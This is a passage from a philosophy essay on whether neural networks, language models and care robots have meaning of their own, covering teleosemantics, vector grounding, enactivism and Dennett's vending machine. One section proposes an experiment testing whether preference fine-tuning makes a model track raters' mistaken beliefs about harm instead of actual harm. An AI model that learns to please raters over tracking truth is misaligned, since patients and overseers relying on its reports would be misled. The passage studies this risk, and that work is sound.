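respecting a refusal: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32

Neglect is nearest, so the robot treats the case as neglect.

Churchland proposed that two individuals share a concept if it occupies a similar place in their spaces. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that a place is only defined relative to a set of axes, and different individuals have different axes. The distance between (0.1, 0.5) and (0.74, 0.82, 0.2), for example, is undefined. Matching the axes by what they stand for, such as severity of harm or the patient's wishes, would require explaining why an axis stands for severity, which is the problem the space was supposed to solve.

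In 1998 Churchland replied with a measure that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had developed. It ignores the axes and compares the distances between points in one network with the distances between the corresponding points in another. In both robots, neglect is 0.3 from coercion and 0.4 from respecting a refusal, and coercion is 0.5 from respecting a refusal, so the three points form the same triangle. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, giving them different input codes and different numbers of hidden units, and found that the distances matched closely across networks.

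This answers the complaint that the spaces can't be compared, but it doesn't explain what they represent. A network for sorting meat could contain the same triangle, as Ressler's example of pork and morality suggests. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts that a match between a model's structure and the world's is not enough on its own. It argues that the match can ground content if the system uses it to succeed at a task, and whether text-trained models do so is an open empirical question.

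### How a state can be wrong

The simplest way to connect a state with the world is through its causes. Smoke carries information about fire because fire produces it. Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that mental content begins with information of this kind. A state that horses reliably cause would carry information about horses.

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the inside of neural networks, explains the problem with theories that define meaning by correlation alone. Suppose someone's horse state also becomes active when a cow stands outside the window at night. We want to say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But the state correlates with both horses and cows at night, so under such a theory it means "horse or cow at night", and the person has not made a mistake and never could.

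Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain how a representation can be mistaken. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive, which is why animals still have hearts. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise isn't part of their function because it didn't help those animals survive. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representation in 1984. If a state has the function of indicating horses and a cow activates it, the state is malfunctioning, and we call that malfunction a mistake. The state's history sets the standard for correctness, so no interpreter has to supply it.

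Dretske adopted functions too, and in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he held that they can come from learning. Through learning, a state that indicates something can come to control an animal's movements because of what it indicates, and it then has the function of indicating that thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that language models did not evolve, so a theory that relies on evolution alone can't explain what they represent. It points to Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, which accepts other sources of function.

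Teleosemantics does not always settle what a state represents. A frog's visual system makes its tongue strike at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are usually flies. Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food, because the strike helped ancestral frogs only when it brought in food. Karen Neander holds that it represents a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the visual system can detect. They can agree about everything that happened to the frog's ancestors and still disagree about what the state represents. The same disagreement arises when training rewards a network for matching people's opinions about harm.

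One reader of the dialogue replied that history is unnecessary, suggesting that a horse state is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. The idea is attractive for a robot that acts on its predictions. But it gives an odd result for a model trained only to predict text, because "the earth is flat" may be an excellent prediction of what comes next in a document. For the model to be wrong about the earth, it needs some standard of success other than predicting words.

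### Vectors that refer

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (circulated in 2023, final version published in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière try to find that standard in the way developers train language models. The title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

They try to counter the intuition behind a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of the signals without ever seeing a coconut or a tree. It then cuts the cable and answers both speakers itself. Its answers may look right, but it seems to mean nothing by them, and a language model trained on text seems to be in the same position.

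Part of the trouble, Coelho Mollo and Millière think, is that writers use "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "insulin" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The word and the hormone |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations | The word and a stored image of a vial |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Insulin" and "diabetes" |
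| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of a word | A nurse and a patient settle which insulin they mean |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | The word and its entry in a drug database |

Only referential grounding connects representations to the world. An image of a vial is itself a representation, so something must still explain why it is about vials. The same is true of other words, another speaker's understanding and a database entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. On this view, Harnad's proposal to attach names to sensory categories falls short because it connects one kind of internal representation to another.

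They set two conditions for referential grounding, both from teleosemantics. A state must stand in causal-informational relations to the thing it is about, and it must have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information.

They consider the causal condition easier to meet. A language model has no direct contact with uranium, but neither do most people, yet their thoughts about enriched uranium are still about uranium. People learned of it from others, and the model learned of it from text people wrote. The form of language also reflects facts about the world. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened.

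A student would not have a thought about uranium without teachers and books, but once she has it, its meaning doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Derived meaning, like that of the thermometer's display, does. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's states are like the student's thought, so their meaning can be intrinsic even though humans were involved in their origin.

Cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding anything about them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's states could have content in the same modest way. They do not attribute understanding, knowledge or consciousness to language models.

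### What preference fine-tuning selects

The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at that is measured against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preference fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the one in each pair with more truth and fewer falsehoods. The model is then trained with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

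Suppose the judges prefer "Missing insulin can be dangerous" to "Missing insulin is harmless", and the model starts by giving each answer a probability of 0.02. After some training, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. The method compares how far each has moved from its starting value:

ln(0.03 / 0.02) − ln(0.01 / 0.02) = 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099

If we leave out a constant that limits how far the model may drift, the same function that squeezed the care robot's sum turns this into 0.75, up from 0.5 at the start. Training pushes the figure towards 1 for every pair.

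Across thousands of pairs, an internal state that helps the model distinguish true answers from false ones also helps it satisfy the judges, so training tends to preserve that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state acquires the function of carrying information about the world. The model doesn't have to be reliable, because a state can have this function and fail at it, as a heart can. A false answer then counts as a misrepresentation. They think helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common aims of fine-tuning, also depend on the world, although factual accuracy is their clearest case.

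Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning could make the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since models are already impressive before fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is a separate matter, since simple animals have meaningful states and a complex system might produce impressive output without having any. That seems right. Calling fine-tuning marginal is also less accurate now, since they note in a 2026 blog post that it has become more and more central to what the models can do.

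By an extraordinary coincidence, a model's random starting weights could be identical to those of a fully trained model. The untrained model would then give the same answers, including the same advice about insulin. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states would have no content, because nothing selected them, though even brief training would begin to give them some. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has a reason to reject teleosemantics, but that reason applies equally to the older case of a human duplicate formed by a lightning strike.

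### What prediction alone might select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that a model could acquire content before any fine-tuning. If a text covered 1,000 situations and people could describe each in 10,000 ways, a model that memorised sentences would need to store ten million of them. Keeping track of the 1,000 situations and learning how people put them into words would take far less storage. Training a model with limited capacity should therefore favour states that track what the text is about.

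Their best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found directions in its activation space that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the model's internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the model was itself using the record.

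In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw on similar research to argue that several leading theories of representation favour the view that language models represent the world. Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a conversation about a patient doesn't determine the patient's condition. A sceptic can therefore call the Othello board a pattern in the transcript. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the argument to domains where predicting text provides the right kind of learning signal.

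They also think a model might acquire such a function temporarily from examples in its prompt. In one experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other words. Success depended on the colours, not just on which words usually occur together.

On this account, cameras and robot bodies do not by themselves add meaning. A robot called SayCan used a language model to break an instruction into steps that a separate controller carried out. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the body added nothing to what the model's states were about. RT-2, by contrast, learned to turn images and instructions into movements that achieved a goal. Such training can select states because they help the robot change its surroundings in the right way. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's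 Gemini Robotics as a more recent example. A care robot would gain no meaning from an added language model unless what happened to the patients also changed the model.

### Borrowed contact

Critics in 2026 accepted much of the teleosemantic framework but disputed what training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's output. The paper doesn't count this against the models' abilities, because it also argues that a system can understand things, in a way that matters for dealing with the world, without having states directed at the world.

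*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) had made the related point that text-only models reach truths about the world only through the people who supply data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths. Ruyant argues similarly in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that the models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, rather than representing the world directly.

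In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) uses the frog to explain the difference. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so what its states represent is also what selects them. A language model's training selects for acceptable text. The raters have contact with the world and judge whether an answer is true, but they judge it against their own beliefs, and the model receives only a score. In Cojocariu's terms, the model's selection history borrows its connection with the world from the raters.

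Cojocariu gives the example of settlers who take a language model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" changes with the weaker gravity. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written by the settlers. He concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

The Mars case is weaker evidence against meaning in trained networks than it seems. A settler who slept through the landing might also suggest stepping outside, and we would say that she was wrong about where she was. A state that doesn't update can still be about something. If the model's advice is false, and not just useless, its words must already have some content. Cojocariu can reply that the settler will learn better when she looks out of the window, whereas the model has no such way to find out.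 That reply applies to a model that only receives text, but not to one that reads the habitat's pressure sensors.

His remark about scores is harder to answer. In the insulin calculation, only the judges' choice distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. If the judges had believed that missing insulin was harmless, training would have moved the probabilities the other way by the same steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example assumes that judges pick the more truthful answer, which hides the difference between rewarding truth and rewarding what judges believe is true.

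The objection doesn't cover all training. When developers reward a program for passing its tests, or a robot for getting a cup onto a shelf, the result depends on what it does, even though people chose the goal. This wouldn't satisfy Cojocariu either, because he thinks organisms achieve grounding through encounters that concern them, and adding a camera to a system trained in bulk on data doesn't provide that.

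Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that a model's contact with the world is indirect and asks how it could work inside the model. Rhee, a physicist, thinks it is too simple, even for people, to picture a word as hooking onto an object. Someone who can use the word "Paris" can tell the French city from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, and accept correction about it. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People leave traces of these profiles in the text they write, and training turns the traces into numerical relations.

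An example with two-number vectors shows the kind of relation Rhee means. Let the vector for "France" be (1, 0) and the vector for "Texas" be (0, 1). Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model's internal state is (2, 0.5). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a score of 2 for "France" and 0.5 for "Texas". If these were the only options, the standard conversion into probabilities would give "France" e² / (e² + e^0.5), or about 0.82. After "Paris is a small town in", the state might be (0.5, 2), and "Texas" would get the 0.82 because the context has selected a different profile for "Paris".

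Rhee concludes that models may have a "derivative, language-mediated" form of reference. Here "derivative" means inherited through language, which is compatible with having meaning that no interpreter supplies. The account explains how a model could use inherited reference. But the numbers alone don't make the vector refer to France, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary language with the same statistics as English would produce the same products and the same 0.82. Rhee still needs the history of human language to connect the vector with the country.

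### Symbols for actions

Taddeo and Floridi's action-based semantics is the theory behind their robot, which forms symbols from its own actions. The robot starts without language, so it doesn't borrow its contact with the world from language. It consists of two linked machines. One senses and acts, while the other monitors the first machine's internal states and assigns a symbol to each, treating sufficiently similar states as the same. Shared words come later, when several such robots interact.

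Nobody rates this robot, so no rater can mislead it. But its first symbols are about its own states, and harm to a patient is not one of the robot's actions and can result from different ones. Handing over the wrong pill and failing to hand over the right one would put the robot into different states, although both might cause the same harm. To group them together, the robot would have to register what happens to patients and treat it as important, and someone would have to explain where that importance came from without breaking the Z condition. Action-based semantics also deliberately omits the functions that teleosemantics uses to explain mistakes. It offers a plausible account of how a robot could begin to acquire a symbol for "turn left", but no clear account of how it could acquire one for "harm".

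### Harm, or what raters believe about harm

Suppose developers fine-tune a care robot's language model on people's ratings. Raters read descriptions of patients refusing medicine and the robot's proposed responses, and they mark down any response they think would leave a patient in danger. Engineers later find an internal state that becomes active when a refusal is dangerous and makes the robot report the refusal. The state might track harm or what raters believe about harm.

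Harm and the raters' beliefs about harm usually coincide. But if the raters misjudge 100 of 1,000 refusals, a state that followed harm perfectly would agree with the ratings in 900 cases, and a state that followed the raters' beliefs would agree in all 1,000. Training on the ratings therefore favours a state that follows the raters' beliefs, provided that the network can learn them.

Whether it can depends on the kind of mistake. If the 100 errors are random slips by tired raters, nothing in the descriptions predicts them, and following harm is the best the network can do. But raters may share a misconception, such as that a patient who feels well can safely skip a blood-pressure drug, when some of these drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. The network can learn this mistake as easily as the truth, and the ratings will reward it for doing so.

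An experiment could separate the two by creating such a misconception on purpose:

1. Researchers simulate a hospital ward with invented drugs, so that no existing text mentions them. The simulation fixes what happens when a patient misses each drug.
2. They train a language model to predict the ward's records, which include later outcomes. The model can now learn which missed doses cause harm.
3. They tell a group of raters, falsely, that one family of dangerous drugs is safe to miss and that one family of harmless ones is dangerous. The raters then judge the model's responses, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these judgements alone.
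4. Using only drugs that the raters are right about, the researchers train a simple classifier to find the internal state that signals danger. For these drugs harm and belief agree, so the classifier has no reason to prefer either.
5. They read the same state for the drugs that the raters are wrong about. If it becomes active for the dangerous drugs that raters think safe, it is following harm. If it becomes active for the harmless drugs that raters fear, it is following their beliefs.
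6. They switch the state on and off, as researchers did with the squares in Othello-GPT, to check that it controls whether the robot reports.

A control group of raters with a different false belief would show whether the state changes with the belief. In another version, the researchers would replace the ratings with rewards based on what happened to the simulated patients. The model could also have two states, one left over from the records that follows harm and another that follows the raters' beliefs. Switching each on and off would then show which one the robot acts on.

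If the state that controls reporting follows harm even where the raters are wrong, that counts against the claim that fine-tuning redirects it towards human beliefs. If it follows the raters' beliefs, a defender can still say that it represents harm but gets it wrong, much as Millikan says that a frog striking at a pellet misrepresents it as food. The comparison is strained, because the pellet does the frog no good, while the robot's mistaken report earns the highest rating. If the network were trained on ratings alone, that report would be a failure only by our standard, not by the network's own.

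Children also learn about danger from adults who are sometimes wrong, and we don't conclude that a child's word "dangerous" is about adults' beliefs. But a child who hears that the stove is safe can touch it and find out. A care robot that learned from what happened to its patients could discover its teachers' mistakes in a similar way. If it learned only from ratings, mistaken raters would give its correct answers low scores.

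## The case that meaning requires a system with something at stake

Suppose the care robot learns from what happens to its patients, so that mistaken raters no longer mislead it. It fails to report a patient's refusal, the patient collapses, and training adjusts the robot's weights. Only the patient has lost anything. Biologists, philosophers and roboticists who take the enactive approach argue that this is why the robot's states mean nothing to the robot. They think it makes little difference whether a machine runs on written rules or learned weights. In their view, meaning depends on things mattering to a system, and things can matter only to a system that must act to keep itself going.

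The case starts from the philosopher Hans Jonas's contrast between a target-seeking torpedo and a hunting animal. Both steer by feedback, but the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while the animal exists only as long as it keeps up certain processes, which can fail. *Life is precious because it is precarious* (Froese, 2017) therefore traces meaning to the possibility of death.

### A cell that makes itself

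In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the minimal organisation of a living thing as autopoiesis, or self-production. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use Varela's later definition, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products continually regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a living cell, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals of metabolism from drifting away.

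Paul Bourgine and John Stewart reduced this to a mathematical model with four substances:

1. Substance A enters from outside through a membrane made of C.
2. The inner surface of the membrane helps pairs of A combine into B, which can't pass through an intact membrane.
3. Pieces of C decay into D, which drifts off and leaves a hole.
4. When a B meets a hole, it turns into C and repairs it.

Suppose the membrane has 1,000 pieces and 2 percent of them decay each minute. The cell then needs 20 Bs a minute for repairs, which take 40 As to make. If only 30 As arrive, the cell makes 15 Bs and five holes stay open. There is then less membrane to help the reaction, and Bs escape through the larger holes, so the shortage can get worse until the cell falls apart.

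Self-production alone sets only a crude standard, since all events that don't destroy the cell count as equally good. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a second property, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it changes course before reaching them. Enactive writers call the result sense-making, in which the system responds to things according to how they affect its survival.

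The bacterium *E. coli* looks for sugar by swimming in straight runs, broken up by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards sugar last longer than its runs away. Sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it, and this relation holds whether or not an observer interprets it. Froese and Ziemke locate meaning in this relation rather than in the sugar or in the bacterium's internal states.

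The account also allows for mistakes. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolise. A bacterium that does this spends energy and gets none back, so it makes a mistake by the standard of its own survival. Unlike the standard in teleosemantics, this one doesn't depend on history. A bacterium assembled by chance in a lightning strike would immediately have a stake in sugar.

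However, the enactive account explains less than teleosemantics tries to. Survival can make sugar good and acid bad for a cell, but this doesn't explain how a nurse's belief that a patient has a fever can be true or false, or how it differs from the belief that he has an infection when both call for the same action. Froese and Ziemke would consider it unfair to demand such an explanation, since they don't think that thoughts are about things because of internal content that matches the world. But if intrinsic meaning includes being true or false of something, they have described at most the beginnings of it.

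### A number called hunger

Domenico Parisi gave a robot two inputs meant to encode hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke regard any talk of this robot's desire to drink as metaphor. The inputs affect its behaviour, but observers supply their meaning, as they would for a written rule.

A care robot might have a variable named "hunger" that rises as its battery runs down. When the variable passes 0.8, the robot goes to its charger. If a programmer reversed the rule, the robot would avoid the charger and end up stuck in a corridor until someone plugged it in, but it would still be the same robot. A bacterium that swam away from every source of food would soon starve and cease to exist.

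EcoBot-II is a harder case, because it powers itself with microbes that digest raw organic matter. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that gathers enough to keep running. They still say its need for energy comes from outside, since the robot doesn't produce itself. But they notice that its foraging feeds the microbes and the microbes power its foraging, so the loop might count as a self-sustaining system even though the robot doesn't.

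This suggestion creates a difficulty for them, because if a system is autonomous only under some ways of dividing up the world, an observer's interpretation seems to matter again. The best reply is that the loop exists however we describe the system, and the description only determines whether we notice it. Froese and Ziemke admit, though, that nobody yet knows how to identify a self-sustaining system outside chemistry. In chemical systems, a membrane at least shows where to look.

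### Two requirements for an artificial agent

From the biology they derive two principles for designing an artificial agent with a perspective of its own:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity, at some level of description.
- It must actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

"Enactive Artificial Intelligence" argues that an artificial agent must generate its own identity and must regulate its interactions with its environment to stay viable. It says both principles are necessary and that research will probably add more. It calls the first the hard problem of enactive AI, arguing that it rules out the two usual ways of making a robot. An engineer who assembles a robot has imposed its identity, and artificial evolution needs ready-made individuals to select from. Researchers would instead have to design conditions in which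 an agent forms by itself.

Regulation is easier to achieve. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots that approached lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left the range, its incoming connections changed. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first turned away from the light. This pushed their neurons out of range, and the connections kept changing until the activity settled. Some of the robots then approached lights again, although evolution had never exposed them to swapped sensors. But the robots did not set the range themselves, and nothing guaranteed that their neurons would settle only when they reached the light.

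Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki came closer to self-production with a simulated cell that drifted towards higher concentrations of its raw material as its membrane broke and healed. The cell could not regulate this movement. In 2009, Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that satisfied both principles.

### The difference from Searle

Searle also thinks a body isn't enough. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, recount his 1980 answer to the proposal to put the computer inside a robot. The camera delivers more symbols and the motors turn symbols into movement, but the man shuffling them still doesn't know what they mean. Bishop and Nasuto connect this with a recent argument by Alexander Lerchner. Sensors convert light or pressure into digits, a program computes with them, and motors convert the results into force. The program deals only with digits, so it has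 no more contact with the world than Searle's man.

Stated like this, the argument applies to brains as well as programs. Eyes convert light into nerve signals, and the visual cortex receives only those signals. If conversion cuts a program off from the world, it should cut the cortex off too. A defender has to find some other difference between neurons and circuits, and enactivists propose one.

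Searle left the brain's causal powers unspecified, but Froese and Ziemke name two necessary conditions, self-production and adaptivity, and researchers can check whether a system meets them. A bacterium meets both without having a brain. The conditions concern organisation, so they don't obviously exclude other materials, although Froese and Ziemke allow that the chemistry may matter. Enactive writers disagree about whether a computer simulation of such an organisation could also be an instance of it, and Searle would say it couldn't. Bishop and Nasuto combine the two traditions, but their conclusion is about consciousness. They think it depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism and might one day occur in an artificial system.

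Naming the conditions doesn't explain why they produce concern. Froese and Ziemke concede that their claim about metabolism does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the whole theory is. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, yet few people think that wax matters to the flame. An enactivist can point out that the flame builds no membrane and doesn't search for more wax when it runs low. But it is still unclear why a membrane and a search for fuel should make anything matter to a self-sustaining process.

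### Habits in place of metabolism

Metabolism also seems too narrow a basis for human concerns. The MedEthEx patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds cares a great deal about refusing, even though it lowers the chance of survival.

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) discusses a proposal by Di Paolo that might explain such concerns and would be easier to build. Under this proposal, a robot need not produce its own body if its patterns of movement sustain themselves. The paper's everyday examples are habits such as smoking or drinking coffee in the morning. Each repetition strengthens the habit, which would fade if the person stopped. A network of habits that support one another could give the robot something to maintain, and therefore norms and goals.

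A simple habit takes only a few lines of code. Suppose a robot's tendency to use a certain corridor has a strength of 1.0, loses 0.1 each day and regains 0.1 with each trip. The robot makes the trip daily as long as the strength is at least 0.5. If builders close the corridor for six days, the strength falls to 0.4 and the habit is gone. The pattern sustained itself and could fail, but it is hard to believe anything was at stake for the robot. Di Paolo has in mind a network of patterns, each of which depends on others. A network would be more robust, but someone would still have to explain why its continuation matters to the robot when the single habit's doesn't.

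Kiverstein and colleagues look for a mathematical description in Karl Friston's free energy principle. Free energy roughly measures how badly incoming signals fit the predictions of a system's internal model, and the principle holds that organisms stay in the states typical of their kind by minimising it. But the same mathematics describes two synchronised pendulums as if each were inferring the other's state. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore compare a system to an agent only if it chooses actions based on expected future free energy. In one simulation, an artificial bacterium learned to swim up a chemical gradient by choosing actions this way.

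Critics reply that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical exchange between system and surroundings, whereas an agent controls the exchange. They add that the equations can't capture open-ended changes in an organism's history, such as metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to give up, but they acknowledge that the models needed to answer the objection about history did not yet exist. Even a model that described sense-making correctly would not produce it, because the simulated bacterium can't starve.

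### Whether meaning changes what a system does

One of the people who developed this approach came to think that it left part of the problem unsolved. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) still agree that things have meaning for living beings because those beings' existence is precarious. But they argue that if physics and chemistry completely determine when a bacterium tumbles, the fact that sugar matters to it seems to make no difference to what it does. A robot could then have the same sensors and make the same movements without anything having meaning for it.

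Some proponents of the view that meaning requires a system with something at stake compare three ways of fitting the mind into nature. The first adds representations to physical processes, and the second identifies the mind with the dynamics of brain, body and world. They think neither gives meaning a role of its own. They prefer the third, which drops the usual assumption that physical facts fully determine what a living thing does. This leaves room for meaning to make a difference.

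In comments the journal published, one reviewer of the article raised two good objections. An artificial agent could make undetermined decisions, based on a quantum model, without understanding what any of them meant. A person might also be unable to act otherwise and still understand why they act. Elsewhere in the exchange, Froese and Taguchi answer that they have not explained how an intention moves a body, and claim only that their account allows this in principle.

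Meaning could help explain behaviour in a less drastic way. The relation between sugar and survival can explain why bacteria tumble as they do without intervening in each tumble, because ancestors that swam towards food left more descendants. This explanation is compatible with determinism, but it relies on evolutionary history, which the enactive account was supposed to do without.

### Constraints that a designer installs

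Menant (2013), in *Turing Test, Chinese Room Argument, Symbol Grounding Problem. Meanings in Artificial Agents*, offers a model of meaning that applies to both animals and machines. A system has an internal constraint, such as staying alive. When it receives information connected with that constraint, it generates a meaning, which is the connection itself, and uses it to select an action. For example, when a paramecium, a single-celled organism, senses acid in the water, it generates the meaning that acid is incompatible with staying alive, and swims away.

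Menant thinks that data processing can be transferred to a machine but that a living thing's constraint can't, because nobody understands what life is. Artificial agents have only the constraints their designers gave them, such as winning at chess or avoiding obstacles, so the meanings they generate are derived from their designers. To get around this, Menant suggests extending a living thing into a machine, and mentions robots with living neurons in their control circuits.

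The argument from ignorance is weak, because people can pass on a drive without understanding it. They bred dogs to herd sheep long before anyone knew what a gene was. Menant also inferred that machines couldn't pass the Turing test. But Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Menant could still say that the model imitates people without meaning anything, but he could no longer cite failure on the test as evidence.

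The remaining distinction is between a system's own constraints and those installed from outside. Bourgine and Stewart described a robot that must keep moving on a table without falling off, and counted it as cognitive because it did so. Froese and Ziemke reply that the experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. A robot that crossed the middle would then stop counting as cognitive, though nothing about it had changed.

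Origin alone can't explain the difference. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic genome into a bacterial cell, which then grew and divided. Suppose engineers designed such a genome so that the bacterium could live on only one sugar. They would have chosen what the bacterium needs, but it would still die without that sugar. The case shows that a designer's choice can become a need of the system's own, although the engineers would have borrowed the self-producing machinery from an existing cell rather than built it from nothing.

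A penalty isn't enough either. A programmer could make the table robot erase its memory whenever it crossed the middle. The robot's memory would then depend on where it went, but the programmer could delete that line of code and everything else would still work. Nobody can delete a bacterium's need for energy, because every process that maintains the cell uses energy. This suggests a better test than origin: a constraint is the system's own if the system's continued existence depends on meeting it, and that dependence comes from how the system works rather than from a removable addition.

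A trained network passes only part of this test. Its goals are spread across its weights, so there is often no single line that could be deleted to remove them. But the weights stay intact on disk however badly the model performs. Although developers may discard a version that scores poorly, they also store, copy and repair the weights, none of which the model does by succeeding at its task.

### From having a stake to moral agency

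A stake in one's own survival falls far short of moral concern. Sugar matters to a bacterium, but the hunger of other bacteria doesn't. A care robot that had to obtain its own energy might have a reason to skip a patient's medicine.

Antoni Gomila and Alberto Amengual tried to fill this gap in *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* (2009). They distinguish keeping a robot's behaviour within permissible limits, as in Ronald Arkin's control architecture for military robots, from giving it the abilities it needs to take part in moral life. They argue that full moral autonomy also needs a motivational component, so that the agent appraises events in relation to itself and can interact through moral emotions. For example, a robot could record that it ignored a refusal and lower the probability of doing so again, but guilt also involves minding that one has wronged somebody. If Gomila and Amengual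 are right, a variable called "guilt" has the same defect as the variable called "hunger".

In *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artifacts* (2014), Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby hold that a moral agent must be alive in some substantive sense, as well as self-conscious, suitably embodied, part of a moral culture and able to communicate its moral reasons. They don't object to artefacts as such, and autopoiesis is a natural way to define "alive" without requiring biological ancestors. But autopoiesis is far from sufficient for moral agency on their account, since a bacterium is autopoietic and meets almost none of the other conditions.

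Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also start from a bacterium, which they regard as a basic agent because it adjusts itself and its course to survive. They deny that current AI systems reach even this level, because these systems optimise objectives that people specified, and language models react to prompts without learning from experience as they go. In their view, full autonomy goes beyond basic agency and requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and examining the values one acts on. In this respect they compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, who can't critically revise the values others have imposed on them.

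Their point about fixed objectives needs the same care as Menant's about constraints, because evolution gave the bacterium its aim and we don't count that against the bacterium. The claim that models are purely reactive is also too strong for systems that write a program, run it, read the errors and change their plan. These systems adapt, at least within a task, but unlike the bacterium, they don't depend on the outcome for their existence.

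Formosa and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a future machine without consciousness could be a moral agent to a limited degree. It might combine learning from cases with explicit ethical principles, recognise what matters morally in a wide range of new situations, and act on its conclusions. In their view, nobody would owe it moral consideration, because it would not experience its interests being met or frustrated. Gomila and Amengual would deny such a machine full moral autonomy if it had no motivation of its own, and Parthemore and Whitby would not count it as a moral agent at all.

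## The case that no meaning is intrinsic, in machines or in people

Sceptics, defenders of trained networks and enactivists disagree about machines, but nearly all assume that people's thoughts have meaning of their own. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected that assumption in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), arguing that human thoughts, like the states of a vending machine, get their meaning from purposes that originate elsewhere. If he is right, having only derived meaning can't disqualify machines without disqualifying people too.

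### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett built his argument on a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug (a worthless disc) as a coin. He first suggested the case in a conversation about misrepresentation, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor called it irrelevant because such devices have only derived meaning.

When someone puts a quarter into an American drinks machine, its coin sensor enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q. Some slugs also cause Q. The owners count this as a mistake, but under the laws of physics a good slug causes Q as reliably as a quarter does. The sensor is a quarter detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector, only because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

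Suppose the machine ends up in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas American mints struck between 1966 and 1984 match US quarters in size, weight and metal, so they also cause Q. Accepting a quarter-balboa becomes correct and accepting a US quarter becomes a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. When the meaning changes depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts counts as a correct detection. If it arrived by accident, that first acceptance means nothing, and Q gets its new meaning only when someone puts the machine to use.

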